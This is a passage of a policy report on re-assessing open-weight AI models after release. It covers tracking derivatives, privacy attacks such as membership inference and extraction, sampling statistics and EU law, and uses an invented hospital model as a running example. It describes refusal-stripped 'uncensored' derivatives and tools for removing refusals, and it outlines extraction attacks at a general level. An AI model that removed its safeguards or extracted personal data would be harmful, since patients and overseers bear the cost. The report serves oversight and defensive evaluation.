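Hugging Face's content policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids content designed to damage or break into computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests will help someone write malicious code if asked, but it doesn't clearly break this rule because its maker may have designed it for a different purpose.

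Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up another by the same uploader, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and models from other uploaders that were openly advertised for cyberattacks. The company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that one and not the others.

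If a platform judges models by their names, uploaders can get around this by choosing different names. Judging models by what they do would mean testing them, which is a lot of work for two million models. Moderators could use the models' family trees to focus on popular models that descend from the most capable ones.

A platform that relies on outside reports can leave many harmful image models online. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had removed some of the deepfake tools that journalists had reported the year before but still hosted many others. Most of the uploaders still had their accounts. Models removed from one site can also reappear on another. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users put 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's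 *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### What stays out of sight

All these methods need something to examine, such as a public page, a file or a model's answer, and a model kept on someone's own computer provides none of these. Genmod covers only what people publish on Hugging Face, so it also misses models on other sites and adapters that companies keep private. Private versions may include the ones that matter most, since a criminal group has little reason to publish its best tools.

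The group's chances with its own five derivatives would vary:

| Derivative | Best way to find it | What could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic version | The base-model entry, or a comparison of weights | The clinic keeps the model on its own server |
| Billing adapter | The base-model entry, since an adapter works only with a matching model | The software firm never publishes the adapter |
| Chat merge | A comparison of weights after subtracting the public base | The hospital model makes up only a small part of the merge |
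| Laptop version | The base-model entry, or a comparison of weights | The volunteer passes the file on privately |
| Student model | A comparison of answers | Other medical models give similar answers |

If the group finds only four of the five derivatives, it can't tell from its search that a fifth exists. It should therefore report its search method and date, and not describe the result as a complete list. Re-assessing a sample of derivatives has the same problem, because the sample can include only those someone has found.

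### What tracking costs developers

Every row in the CNIL's data on the model family tree refers to the person who uploaded a model or dataset. Berkouk and Charles explain that the rows remain personal data even without the pseudonyms, because anyone can look up the model on Hugging Face and see who published it. They identified no risk from the project, as the data is public and not particularly sensitive. Uploaders can object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion, although each deletion could leave a gap in the tree.

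That judgement may be too optimistic for some people. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to advise gay teenagers in a hostile country has good reasons to stay anonymous, and a list of everything their account has built would give more material to an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues used to identify people. The tree can also help attackers. For instance, someone needs several fine-tuned versions of an unpublished base model to reconstruct it, and a search for siblings could find them in seconds.

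Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to the loss of privacy, but he also told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what AI may say and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available in case platforms remove the models made with it.

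His argument is strongest against a duty to register every derivative or to ask permission for it. Such a duty would burden students and small companies, while people with something to hide would exchange files privately. The argument is weaker against recording where a model came from, because that doesn't stop anyone from making or sharing one.

Much of that record doesn't require anyone's name. Training and merging software could automatically fill in the base-model entry and add a checksum that identifies the exact file. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub display the licences of a model's sources next to its own and warn users when they conflict. The hobbyist who made the chat merge could then stay anonymous while the hospital group would still learn that the merge exists.

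## How can a released model be re-assessed, and when?

A developer that has found its model's derivatives must then work out which of its old test results no longer hold. Repeating every test on every version would be too expensive, so a re-assessment starts from the release assessment and repeats only the parts whose findings later events could have changed.

There is no agreed way to re-assess a released model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. Its open questions include who should monitor AI systems after release, how often, what should trigger a new evaluation and when to stop. One workshop participant said that evaluations by outsiders are often one-off.

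### The five steps

The existing proposals fit together into a procedure with five steps:

1. The developer records the assumptions of the release assessment: the exact file, the attacks and tools, the testers' time and money, the outside data they allowed for, and the rival models they compared.
2. Someone goes through this record later and marks every assumption that has changed.
3. Testers repeat the tests that depend on those assumptions, using current methods.
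4. They run the same tests on a sample of derivatives.
5. They revise the conclusion and publish it with a date, a description of the method and a list of what they did not test.

The later steps depend on the quality of the record. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of companies that host their own models, set three conditions for repeating a published safety evaluation: the evaluation must name a unique identifier for the tested model, that model must remain accessible, and the method must be detailed enough for an outsider to follow. Open weights can easily meet the first two conditions, because a checksum identifies the file and copies stay in circulation. The third is harder to meet. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, published no scores for the versions of Inkling whose refusals it had suppressed, so a later tester has nothing to compare a new score with.

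Many developers may have done little evaluation before release that they could repeat. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways of evaluating open-weight models that take their particular risks into account. It also reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled proposals 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none of them. Re-assessing those models would mean assessing them adequately for the first time.

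A good record also includes the developer's reasons for publishing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, recommends stating these reasons so that people can test them against later events. Suppose a developer publishes because it expects rival open models to catch up within six months. If they haven't caught up after 18 months, the release added more risk than the developer assumed, even if every test result was correct.

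Testers repeating a test should first run it exactly as before. If the old method gives a different result on the same weights file, the cause is a change in the software or chance, and they need to account for that before attributing the difference to a better attack.

Re-assessing fixed weights has an advantage over testing new models, whose training data may include leaked test questions. A model published in 2025 cannot have been trained on questions that leaked in 2026. Similarly, a medical letter that the developer kept out of training will always be a valid comparison for the original weights. Neither is true of derivatives, since someone may have fine-tuned them on the questions or the letter.

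### Fixed dates or triggers

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as once a year. It is easy to plan and for outsiders to check. But if important events happen at random times, the next annual test comes six months later on average, and sometimes almost a year later. In years without important events, the testers repeat work unnecessarily.

A trigger is an event that starts a re-assessment whenever it happens. Different events call for different tests:

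| Event | What to repeat | Who probably notices first |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly better attack on training data | Membership inference and extraction | Privacy researchers |
| A large leak of related records | The calculation of how confident an attacker could be | The organisation that lost the records |
| A derivative that becomes widely used | Privacy and safety tests on that derivative | The hosting platform |
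| A new agent tool that works with the model | Worst-case tests with the tool attached | Security researchers |
| A much cheaper way to fine-tune | Worst-case tests with the original budget | Machine-learning researchers |
| Better defences | The estimate of harm | The defenders |

Some of these updates take almost no work. After a leak like the stolen appointment list, for example, the testers can put the new share of members into the formula for an attacker's confidence without running the model.

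Triggers work only if somebody watches for them, and gradual changes, such as a steady fall in the cost of an attack, never set them off. A sensible schedule would include a short check of the assumptions every few months, tests whenever a trigger occurs, and a full review every year or two.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI and Z.AI includes "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that should lead developers to retest the affected parts of a model. These are material changes to the training data, post-training, architecture, tool use, agentic abilities or release method. The triggers cover only changes that developers make to their own model or release plans, so a stolen appointment list or a stranger's merge would not count. The framework also calls for developers to review periodically whether the general rise in capabilities has shifted the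 right threshold for release, but it does not specify how often.

Changes in the four factors the framework uses to judge risk could serve as the missing triggers for re-assessment. New agent software changes the setting in which people use the model, and a cheaper attack increases the number of people who could cause harm. A fine-tuning method that draws more capability from the weights raises the level of capability testers should assume. Stricter pharmacy checks make society better able to absorb the harm.

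The framework also sorts models into three risk zones, and the same verdict has different consequences before and after release:

| Zone | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publish the weights in full | Keep watching |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages | Too late to restrict the existing copies |
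| Red: unacceptable | Suspend the release | Turn to measures by platforms, users and others around the model |

The framework specifies what happens to a model that turns red after release, but not to one that turns yellow. Most of the measures it lists for the yellow zone depend on controlling access, which the developer gave up by releasing the weights. A developer who expects a model to turn yellow within a year should therefore treat it as yellow now and keep the option of a restricted release.

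In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) proposed monitoring open-weight models as a group. Its *Recommendations* called on the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act when one was crossed. Each risk was to have early indicators and possible responses. One indicator was how long open models took to match the leading closed ones, a period the agency called the "policymaking runway". The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

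Setting thresholds in advance is useful for a single model too. A developer could commit to retesting the model if an attack doubles the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate, or if a derivative passes 10,000 downloads a month. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could not change them after seeing an awkward result.

When to stop re-assessing a model depends on whether the concern is safety or privacy. Testing an old model for dangerous capabilities helps very little once newer free models can do everything it can. Personal data is different, because a newer chatbot may be better in every respect and still contain none of the hospital group's letters. An attacker who wants those letters would still target the old model.

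### A privacy test that others can repeat

A repeatable privacy test needs fixed sets of records as well as fixed methods. The developer sets aside a random sample of training records and a matched sample that it kept out of training. It can also plant a few invented records during training, whose presence in the model would be hard to explain by guessing. Each re-assessment then runs these attacks on the same records:

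- the best current membership inference attack, with detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%
- extraction, with the probability q for each passage, so that later readers can insert a new number of attempts
- extraction after a little fine-tuning, to see whether forgotten text returns
- a comparison of the model with its public base

The matched records have to be numerous, because a sample of 1,000 outside records says little about a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

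The French project PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) aims to make such tests easier to run. It brings together the CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital experts at PEReN and a research project called IPoP. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the partners want to build a software library, at least partly open source, that unifies how people test the privacy of models. The announcement says that companies rarely use the attacks researchers publish because the literature is scattered, much of the code needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard way to program the tests.

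The partners launched the project in June 2025 and planned to run it for 18 months, until the end of 2026. They also planned trials with government agencies and companies. The announcement doesn't list the attacks in the library, so it is unclear whether the library will cover fine-tuning attacks or comparisons between a derivative model and its base model. Both matter more for open weights than for a hosted model.

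A shared library would make tests much easier to repeat, since a developer could run the latest version on the records it had set aside. But a test with an old version could give false reassurance because it leaves out newer attacks, so any report of the result should include the version number.

### Repeating a worst-case test with current methods

A repeat safety assessment should include two tests. The first keeps the original budget but uses today's methods, to show what the same attacker could now achieve. The second looks for the lowest budget that reproduces the original result, to show who else can now afford it. OpenAI assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss-120b. If a repeat reached the same scores for $50,000, the model would be no more capable than OpenAI had found, but many more people could afford to get those results.

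Testers can start from the most capable public derivative instead of the original weights, as an attacker would, because its maker has already done part of the work. Testers should also use current agent software and train the model on explanations from newer models, because neither was available to the first testers.

The comparison models also need replacing, because a list of them can go out of date within half a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites measurements on cybersecurity tasks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas in evaluations between January and September 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The paper also notes that the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of practice networks, and that the lag between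 release dates isn't the time attackers need to switch models.

A re-assessment can start with a simple test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing evaluations by weighing what they would reveal against the burden they cause, based on the latest estimate of risk. Testers can begin with multiple-choice questions. If a model that doesn't refuse to answer does badly on them, it is unlikely to give expert help on the subject, and the testers can stop there. This works less well for privacy, because a low-effort attack may find nothing even when a more intensive one would succeed.

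Some researchers have re-tested older open models, each time to check a single claim. A later study of GPT-2 found far more memorised text than the first study had. Diwan and colleagues found apparently memorised passages in VaultGemma after Google's own test had found none. Wei, Che and colleagues restored much of the skill with human viruses that Evo 2's developers had tried to keep out of the model. These studies show that re-testing can overturn or narrow a developer's finding, but none repeated a whole release assessment or followed the model's derivatives.

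### How many derivatives to test

A developer's tests apply to the version it tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them, and that the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation. Testing every derivative is rarely possible, but testing a random sample can give a likely upper bound on how many would fail.

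Suppose a model has 10,000 known derivatives. Testers choose 300 at random, and all of them pass. If a share p of all derivatives would fail, the chance of this result is about:

(1 − p)^300

If the failure rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 4.9%, and a higher failure rate makes it even lower. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the models would fail. But an attacker needs only one failing model, and a 1% failure rate would mean 100 of them among 10,000.

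The general rule is that n passes without a failure give an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. To get the limit down to 0.1%, or ten models, the testers would need 3,000 passes. The rule also assumes that the test catches every bad model. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of bad models that the test catches)

With 300 tests and a share of one half, up to 2% of the derivatives, or 200 models, may fail. For privacy tests, which often miss leaks, this correction can matter more than the sample size.

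If three of the 300 fail, the best estimate is still 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 20 and 290 models out of 10,000.

Testers can also sample derivatives in proportion to their downloads, in which case the limit of 1% applies to downloads rather than to models. Suppose a single derivative accounts for 40% of all downloads and leaks personal data. An unweighted random sample of 300 derivatives has only a 3% chance of including it, so the testers would probably report that nearly all derivatives are fine, even though 40% of downloads deliver one that leaks. If they sample in proportion to downloads, they are almost certain to find it.

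Sampling by downloads works well for finding harms that grow with the number of users, such as a chatbot mixing up patients' details. It works poorly for deliberate misuse, because a criminal may choose a version that few people have downloaded. Download counts are also only a rough measure of use, since a company can download a file once and serve a million customers with it.

Testers with a limited budget could check the 50 most popular derivatives and a random sample of the rest. They could also test any other model that its uploader advertises as "uncensored", but should leave these extra models out of the estimated failure rate because they were chosen on suspicion.

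None of these methods covers models that nobody has listed. A version on a private server cannot be selected, however large the sample, so a sample from Hugging Face supports conclusions only about models on Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues collected views from workshop participants, who mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

Indirect evidence can give some indication of how people misuse downloaded models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests looking at abuse of similar hosted models, where the host can see what people attempt, and sharing incident reports. If criminals start using hosted chatbots to forge prescriptions, some are probably trying the same with downloaded models.

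### Who can do the work, and who would pay

Nobody is well placed to carry out all five steps:

| Step | Best placed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Record the assumptions | The developer | It may prefer to keep thresholds and methods secret |
| Check what has changed | Outside researchers or a regulator | It is nobody's job |
| Repeat the privacy tests | The developer, or an auditor with the training records | Outsiders rarely have the records |
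| Repeat the safety tests | Government institutes and well-funded researchers | Computing and specialist staff are expensive |
| Sample the derivatives | The hosting platform | It sees only what people upload |
| Revise and publish the conclusion | The developer, with an outside reviewer | The result may be embarrassing |

Outside researchers can test open weights without permission, but academic journals and the press are more interested in a new weakness than in a report that an old model still behaves as it did. If researchers publish mainly models' failures, the literature will make models look worse than they are. Models that nobody finds interesting will not be retested.

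Governments could do the routine part of re-assessment, though some have shown little interest. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review would miss both the Chinese open models that many American start-ups use and those from American developers.

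Organisations may also avoid monitoring because of its cost, according to participants in the NIST workshops, who said that either monitoring has to become cheap or companies have to accept higher bills. A large developer could set money aside at release for each of the next five years, say 5% a year of what it spent on the original tests. The money should be set aside early because the company may have lost interest in an old model, or gone out of business, by the time a trigger occurs.

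The same rule would be unreasonable for a student who publishes an adapter. Platforms could run cheap automatic tests on such uploads and spread the cost over their paying customers. Public money could pay for testing models that many people rely on but nobody earns much from. Whoever pays should not control publication, or readers will have the same doubts as with METR's review of the gpt-oss test, which needed OpenAI's approval.

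### The hospital group's re-assessment in year 2

The hospital group starts with its two test reports from year 0. Both assume an attacker who has the opening lines of a letter, tries once and knows nothing else about the patients. The safety report also assumes a model without tools. None of these assumptions still holds, so the group repeats both sets of tests. The results below are invented.

The testers first repeat the old extraction test on the same 1,000 letters and again recover nothing. Then they calculate q, the chance that the model continues a letter with exactly its next 50 tokens. For six of the letters, q is at least 0.001, so someone who makes 3,000 attempts on one of them has at least a 95% chance of recovering those 50 tokens. None of 1,000 similar letters from outside the training data has a q that high.

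The first testers picked their 1,000 letters at random, so six in 1,000 suggests about 1,200 among all 200,000 letters, with a plausible range from 440 to 2,600. The attacker still needs the opening lines, but the stolen list makes them easier to guess. The letters begin with the date and the department, which staff did not remove, and the list contains both.

The newer membership inference attack flags 100 of the 1,000 training letters and one of the 1,000 outside letters. At these rates, about 98% of the flags would be right for an attacker who used the stolen list. But one false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The true rate could be as high as 0.56%, in which case just under 90% of the flags would be right. The group notes that it should have set aside more letters in year 0.

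Its search for derivatives turns up four of the five. With so few, it needs no sample and tests the three that can write letters:

| Version | Letters with q of at least 0.001, out of 1,000 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | The year-0 report understated the leak |
| Laptop version | 6 | No different from the original |
| Clinic version | 14 | Fine-tuning has made more of the group's letters recoverable |
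| Chat merge | 1 | Leaks less, but anyone can still download the original |
| Billing adapter | Not tested, because it gives only codes | The software firm has to test it with its own notes |
| Student model | Not found | Unknown |

The clinic version does not reach the level for any of the outside letters, so better prediction alone does not explain its higher count. The group cannot check whether the clinic's own patients are at risk, so it sends its test software to the clinic and offers to help.

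To re-assess safety, the testers remove the refusals from copies of the hospital model and its public base, and give both access to web search. Pharmacists who don't know which model wrote which answer give the two similar grades on questions about poisons. The original report's conclusion that the model added little danger still holds.

The testers also add a test that nobody had thought of in year 0. They mix forged discharge letters with genuine ones and ask pharmacists to pick out the forgeries. The pharmacists accept 30 of 50 forgeries written by the chat merge, 29 of 50 by the newest free chatbot and 18 of 50 by the old public base. The merge now adds almost nothing to what is freely available, but a well-written letter has become poor evidence that a patient needs painkillers.

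The group publishes a new four-page report. It replaces "we recovered no passage" with the estimate of 440 to 2,600 letters, specifies the attacker that estimate applies to, and gives the date of the group's search for derivatives. It leaves out the six letters and the prompts because they would only help someone repeat the attack on real patients.

### If nobody can recall the weights

In their comments on the European anonymisation guidelines, Brännvall and colleagues object that periodic reassessment cannot correct a release that nobody can withdraw, so developers have to apply every protective measure before publishing. In the hospital example, the group now knows that about 1,200 letters are at risk but cannot remove any of them from the copies of the model on other people's computers.

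This is a convincing argument for caution at release. A developer should not publish a doubtful model on the promise that it will keep testing. The guidelines also require an assessment to consider reasonably foreseeable technical developments, and a promise to re-assess next year doesn't meet that requirement. Re-assessment can still be useful, though, because other people can act on the result even if the developer can't change the weights.

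After the forgery test, for example, pharmacies know to ring the ward before they hand out a large supply of painkillers, whichever model the forger used. Hospitals that run the model can switch to another one or stop outsiders from querying it. The clinic can take down its version, which leaks more than the original. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can help make a harmful model obsolete sooner.

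The re-assessment also helps with the next release, because the group now knows that one attempt per letter is a poor test and that it should remove dates and departments from the letters before training. In 2024 the NTIA's *Public Safety* made a similar case for outside audits, arguing that a developer can use the findings to improve its next model and that other developers can avoid the same weakness.

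The reply is much weaker for the patients themselves, because they can't change a diagnosis the way a pharmacy can change its procedures. A patient who learns that a letter may be recoverable can watch for blackmail or fraud, but may otherwise gain only a new worry. Re-assessing privacy risk therefore mostly benefits future patients, while the people whose letters are already in the model bear most of the harm.

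Besides costing money, repeated assessments create security risks. Attackers can use published results to choose which old models to target. To repeat the privacy tests, the developer has to keep the training records, and every stored copy could be stolen. Hospitals keep patient files anyway, but a company that collected its data from the web might have deleted it for good reasons.

Writing down, before testing, what each possible result would change can help limit these costs. Participants in the NIST workshops described the lack of a plan for what to do when monitoring finds something unusual. If the hospital group would do the same thing whether six letters or 60 were at risk, it could skip that test. A bad result on the forgery test would change what the group does, because it would have to phone every pharmacy in the region.

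The harder problem is that developers have reasons not to re-test their released models. A group that never repeats its tests can truthfully go on saying that it recovered no patient's letter, while one that repeats them may have to face patients, journalists and lawyers. For a company with a newer model to sell, testing the old one brings mostly risk. Rao and colleagues quote participants who saw a lack of incentives to report incidents and noted that some organisations would rather shield information that is useful to society but unfavourable to themselves.

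Outside testers can reduce this problem for safety, since they need only the weights. For privacy they also need the training records, so a developer that doesn't want to know the risk can usually prevent anyone else from measuring it. The best time to arrange access is before release, when the developer still wants something from its partners and users. The hospitals that supplied the letters could have made their consent depend on a schedule of tests, a budget and an auditor with access to the records. By year 2 the group already has the letters, so the hospitals have much less to bargain with.

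## What does the law require after release, and what can be done if a model fails?

By year 2 the hospital group knew that someone might recover about 1,200 of its letters from weights that anyone could download. In the EU, its duties depend first on whether the weights count as personal data or are anonymous, which can change over time even though the file stays the same. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the weights only if they are personal data. Any organisation that decides why and how to use them is then a "controller" with duties towards the patients.

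### When weights count as personal data

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is no. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, so authorities have to judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of either of these events:

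- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical methods.
- Someone obtains such data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

This must hold for every person in the training data, and the assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A good average, like the one the hospital group's testers reported in year 0, is therefore not enough.

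The opinion lists five kinds of factors that help decide which means are reasonably likely. For the hospital model, three of them changed within two years:

| Factor | Year 0 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The training data, the model and the training method | 200,000 letters without names | The same |
| The setting of the release | Anyone can download the weights | The same |
| Additional information that helps identify people | None that the testers knew of | The stolen appointment list |
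| The cost and time of getting that information | Someone would have had to break into a hospital's system | A free download |
| The available technology | An older membership attack | A stronger attack, and AI agents that search for names |

An authority may expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on it. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to a model's output may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data. A developer of open weights therefore can't rely on output filters to pass the test.

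According to the EDPB, passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The group's year-0 report therefore didn't show that the model was anonymous.

An authority may conclude that a developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance if it can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures. This can happen even if nobody has extracted data from the model. Ideally, the EDPB wants the documentation to show who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly.

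### How the draft guidelines deal with time

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in July 2026, cover anonymous data of all kinds, including AI models. The EDPB tells assessors to consider reasonably foreseeable technical developments as well as current technology, and it expects AI agents in particular to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. It also recommends safety margins, because a data leak can suddenly give people new means of identifying others. The hospital group should therefore have allowed for the possibility that a patient list would leak.

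If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal data again, and the controller is accountable for any processing of it. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice "wherever possible and as appropriate", which is weaker than a duty. But the GDPR applies even if the developer hasn't noticed the change, so a developer that never checks may be breaking the law without knowing it.

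The draft also covers security incidents. If data was anonymous only because certain other information was secret, and a theft exposes that information, the organisation that suffered the theft has to work out its role and whether it must report a breach. In the example, the hospital that lost the appointment list would have to consider the letters in the published model as well as the names on the list.

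The EDPB accepts a contractual ban, such as a licence clause against identifying patients, only as a supplement to technical measures for keeping the weights anonymous, and doesn't treat it as a legal prohibition. A legal ban counts for more, unless there is evidence, such as earlier breaches in comparable situations, that people are likely to ignore it. The EDPB also warns against relying on a lack of motive to identify patients, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

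The draft gives no percentage at which an attacker's confidence in an inference becomes high enough. In its example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation and is right about one of them, but can only guess which one, so the EDPB doesn't consider the method effective. Someone who applied the membership test to 100,000 leaked letters was in a similar position, because only about half of the flags were right. The appointment list raised that share to about 98%, which is clearly more than a guess, but the status of the 50% case remains open.

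These guidelines are not final. The EDPB set a comment deadline of 30 October 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin still called them a draft on 10 November in *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The GDPR itself may also change. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when data that uses codes instead of names counts as personal. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

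### How the French authority would examine a model

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's opinion into a working method for developers:

1. The developer looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. They include names or exact dates of birth in the training data, rare cases, duplicates, a large number of weights relative to the data, and training without differential privacy.
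2. If the signs point to a risk, as they usually will, the developer attacks the model, starting with the easiest methods.
3. Once an attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that all types of training data are equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to find out which types are really at risk.
4. The developer documents the analysis and regularly checks whether it still holds.

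The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a model is anonymous.

One of the CNIL's examples closely resembles the hospital model. In it, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with codes in place of names. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and assume that data from the reports is just as easy to extract, or it can try stronger attacks on the reports. Further testing takes more work, but it can help the hospital choose safeguards, because a leak of medical reports calls for different ones from a leak of public web pages.

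If a model isn't anonymous, a developer that hosts it can also put it inside a system with restricted access, filtered answers and monitoring. If the whole system resists attacks convincingly enough, using it may fall outside the GDPR. This option is no longer available once the weights are public, because it requires that no user can access the model directly.

If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer must assess whether this is a data breach. It must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and tell those people if the risk is high. The Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require developers to notify the CNIL only when the risk is high. A breach that exposed medical letters would probably still have to be reported.

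The CNIL says that a provider may escape liability for a breach if it carried out a sufficient and well-documented analysis, an unforeseeable advance later made the extraction possible, and the provider reacted properly. This rule is sensible because developers can't test against attacks that don't exist yet, and it gives them a reason to keep good records.

However, it may protect fewer developers than it seems to. Researchers have been publishing better extraction attacks for years, so a developer would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable just because its details were unknown. The hospital group's case would be particularly weak because its testers made only one attempt per letter.

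### Whose knowledge counts

A letter without a name may identify the patient to a ward nurse but not to a stranger. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, such data may or may not be personal under the judgment, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned.

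The same data can therefore be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their data. The EDPB explains that this duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB at that point. By the same reasoning, the hospitals couldn't justify failing to inform patients by arguing that strangers wouldn't recognise anyone in the letters.

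The judgment is hard to apply to open weights because they have no fixed set of recipients. Three people who download the hospital model could be in quite different positions:

- A student runs the model on a laptop, has never heard of the stolen list and keeps the file to herself. For her, the weights may be anonymous.
- A thief has the list and can match letters to names. For the thief, the weights are personal data.
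- The volunteer who made the laptop version has no list either, but uploads the file for everyone, including the thief.

The draft guidelines address the volunteer's situation. If someone is reasonably likely to pass data on, and can't rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and indirectly for the sender too. The same applies to the hospital group, since publishing the weights passes them to everyone. The student's copy could become personal data when she decides to share it.

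None of this is practical for the student. To know whether the GDPR applies to her, she would have to know what lists have leaked and what the latest attacks can do. Publishers can use the EDPB's "simplified approach", in which the assessor ignores differences in what people know and can do. If anyone could use a method to identify someone in the data, the publisher treats the data as personal. That may be too cautious for a file in a locked archive, but it fits published weights well, because the publisher can't choose who receives them.

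### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR covers the privacy side of a re-assessment. Most of the EU's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its AI Act, which places duties on "providers", the companies or people who put general-purpose models on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to the group.

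Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. Under a code of practice from July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply, this work continues after release. Signatories commit to updating their safety report when they have reason to believe that its conclusion no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable. For their most capable models, they normally do so at least every six months. These commitments bind only the original provider.

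The Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it allows only non-commercial use or limits the number of users.

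The bigger gap is for models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations, the law's threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of high-end chip time to train gpt-oss-120b. If each chip carried out 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the total was about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission adds the model to the list, OpenAI probably has no duty under Article 55 to keep its assessment up to date, even though the model's worst-case test is the most thorough described so far for an open model.

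### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative limit: this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of the computing is:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

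Suppose the hospital group's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10^23 calculations, so the limit for a modifier is 2.4 × 10^23. The table compares the group with an invented software company that trains the same base model on a huge new collection of text:

| | Hospital group | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | 200,000 letters of 1,000 tokens, used three times | 6 trillion tokens, used once |
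| Calculations | 2.9 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Compared with the limit | About 8,000 times below it | About 20% above it |
| Result | Not a provider of a new general-purpose model | A provider, with duties for what it changed |

The company has to document its own modification, including the new training data, but it doesn't have to answer for the original training. If the company doesn't know how much computing the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the relevant threshold. The threshold is 10^25 for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

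The rule spares students and small firms from paperwork they could hardly manage. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals or undoing a data filter takes very little. The people who make the most worrying derivatives will nearly always stay far below the limit. Their conduct may break other laws, but the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models don't require them to test what they upload.

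The GDPR sets no minimum amount of computing. A clinic that fine-tunes the hospital model for an hour on a few hundred letters is a controller of its patients' data.

### Rules in California and China

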